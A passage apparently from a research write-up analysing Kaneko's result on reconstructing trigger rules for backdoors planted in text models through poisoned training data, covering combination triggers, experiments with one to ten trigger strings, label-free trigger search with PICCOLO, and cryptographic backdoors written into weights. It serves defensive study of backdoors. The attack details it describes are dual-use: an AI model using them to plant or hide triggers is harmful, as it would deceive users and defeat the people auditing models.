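The proof assumes the defender has correctly labelled examples, including triggered ones. Combination triggers are hard to defend against because those examples are hard to get. If only one text in a million contains "friends", "cinema" and "weekend" together, a defender would need about a billion texts to collect 1,000 triggered ones. Even someone who holds the poisoned training data doesn't know which samples contain the trigger. Kaneko acknowledges that obtaining examples is a separate problem, and that the result covers reconstructing the rule, not detecting a backdoor, setting it off once or removing it.

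The proof also assumes that the rule affects training only through the labels, that the defender knows the rest of the training procedure, and that the training texts resemble those on which the backdoor will be used. A contributor of poisoned text often meets these assumptions, because somebody else runs the training, but a model supplier may not. SOS, for example, falls outside the strict definition because the attacker uses the trigger words to decide which embeddings to train, although its rule is still easy to learn from labelled examples. Kaneko's result does not protect against a supplier who writes a cryptographic check directly into the weights, as Draguns and colleagues did for transformers in 2024.

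In a further experiment, Kaneko planted triggers that required between one and ten strings to appear together, and included texts with only some of the strings as negative samples. The attacker needed more examples as the number of strings grew. The defender, given correct labels, needed the same number or one step more on a scale from 30 to 10,000 in six steps.

Kaneko then removed the correct labels. The defender used PICCOLO to suggest strings, added them to texts and recorded whether they activated the model's backdoor. This worked as well as having the correct labels for one or two strings, and needed about one step more data for three to eight. Some attempts failed with nine strings, and most failed with ten.

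The previous section's argument about strict combinations would predict a worse result than this, since a search should get little guidance from words that have no effect alone. One possible explanation is that the models still responded to some partial triggers. An attack counted as successful once the average of the error rates on triggered and other texts fell to 5%, which could hide frequent firing on partial triggers if they were a small share of the other texts. Another is that PICCOLO searches for several words at once, which can in principle give it a signal that a search for single words would lack. Measuring how often these models fire on partial triggers, their false triggered rate, would help to distinguish the two explanations.

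So no cryptographic barrier stops a defender with enough labelled examples from working out the rule for a trigger learned from poisoned text. Neither result guarantees that a defender can get those examples or tell that a model has a backdoor.
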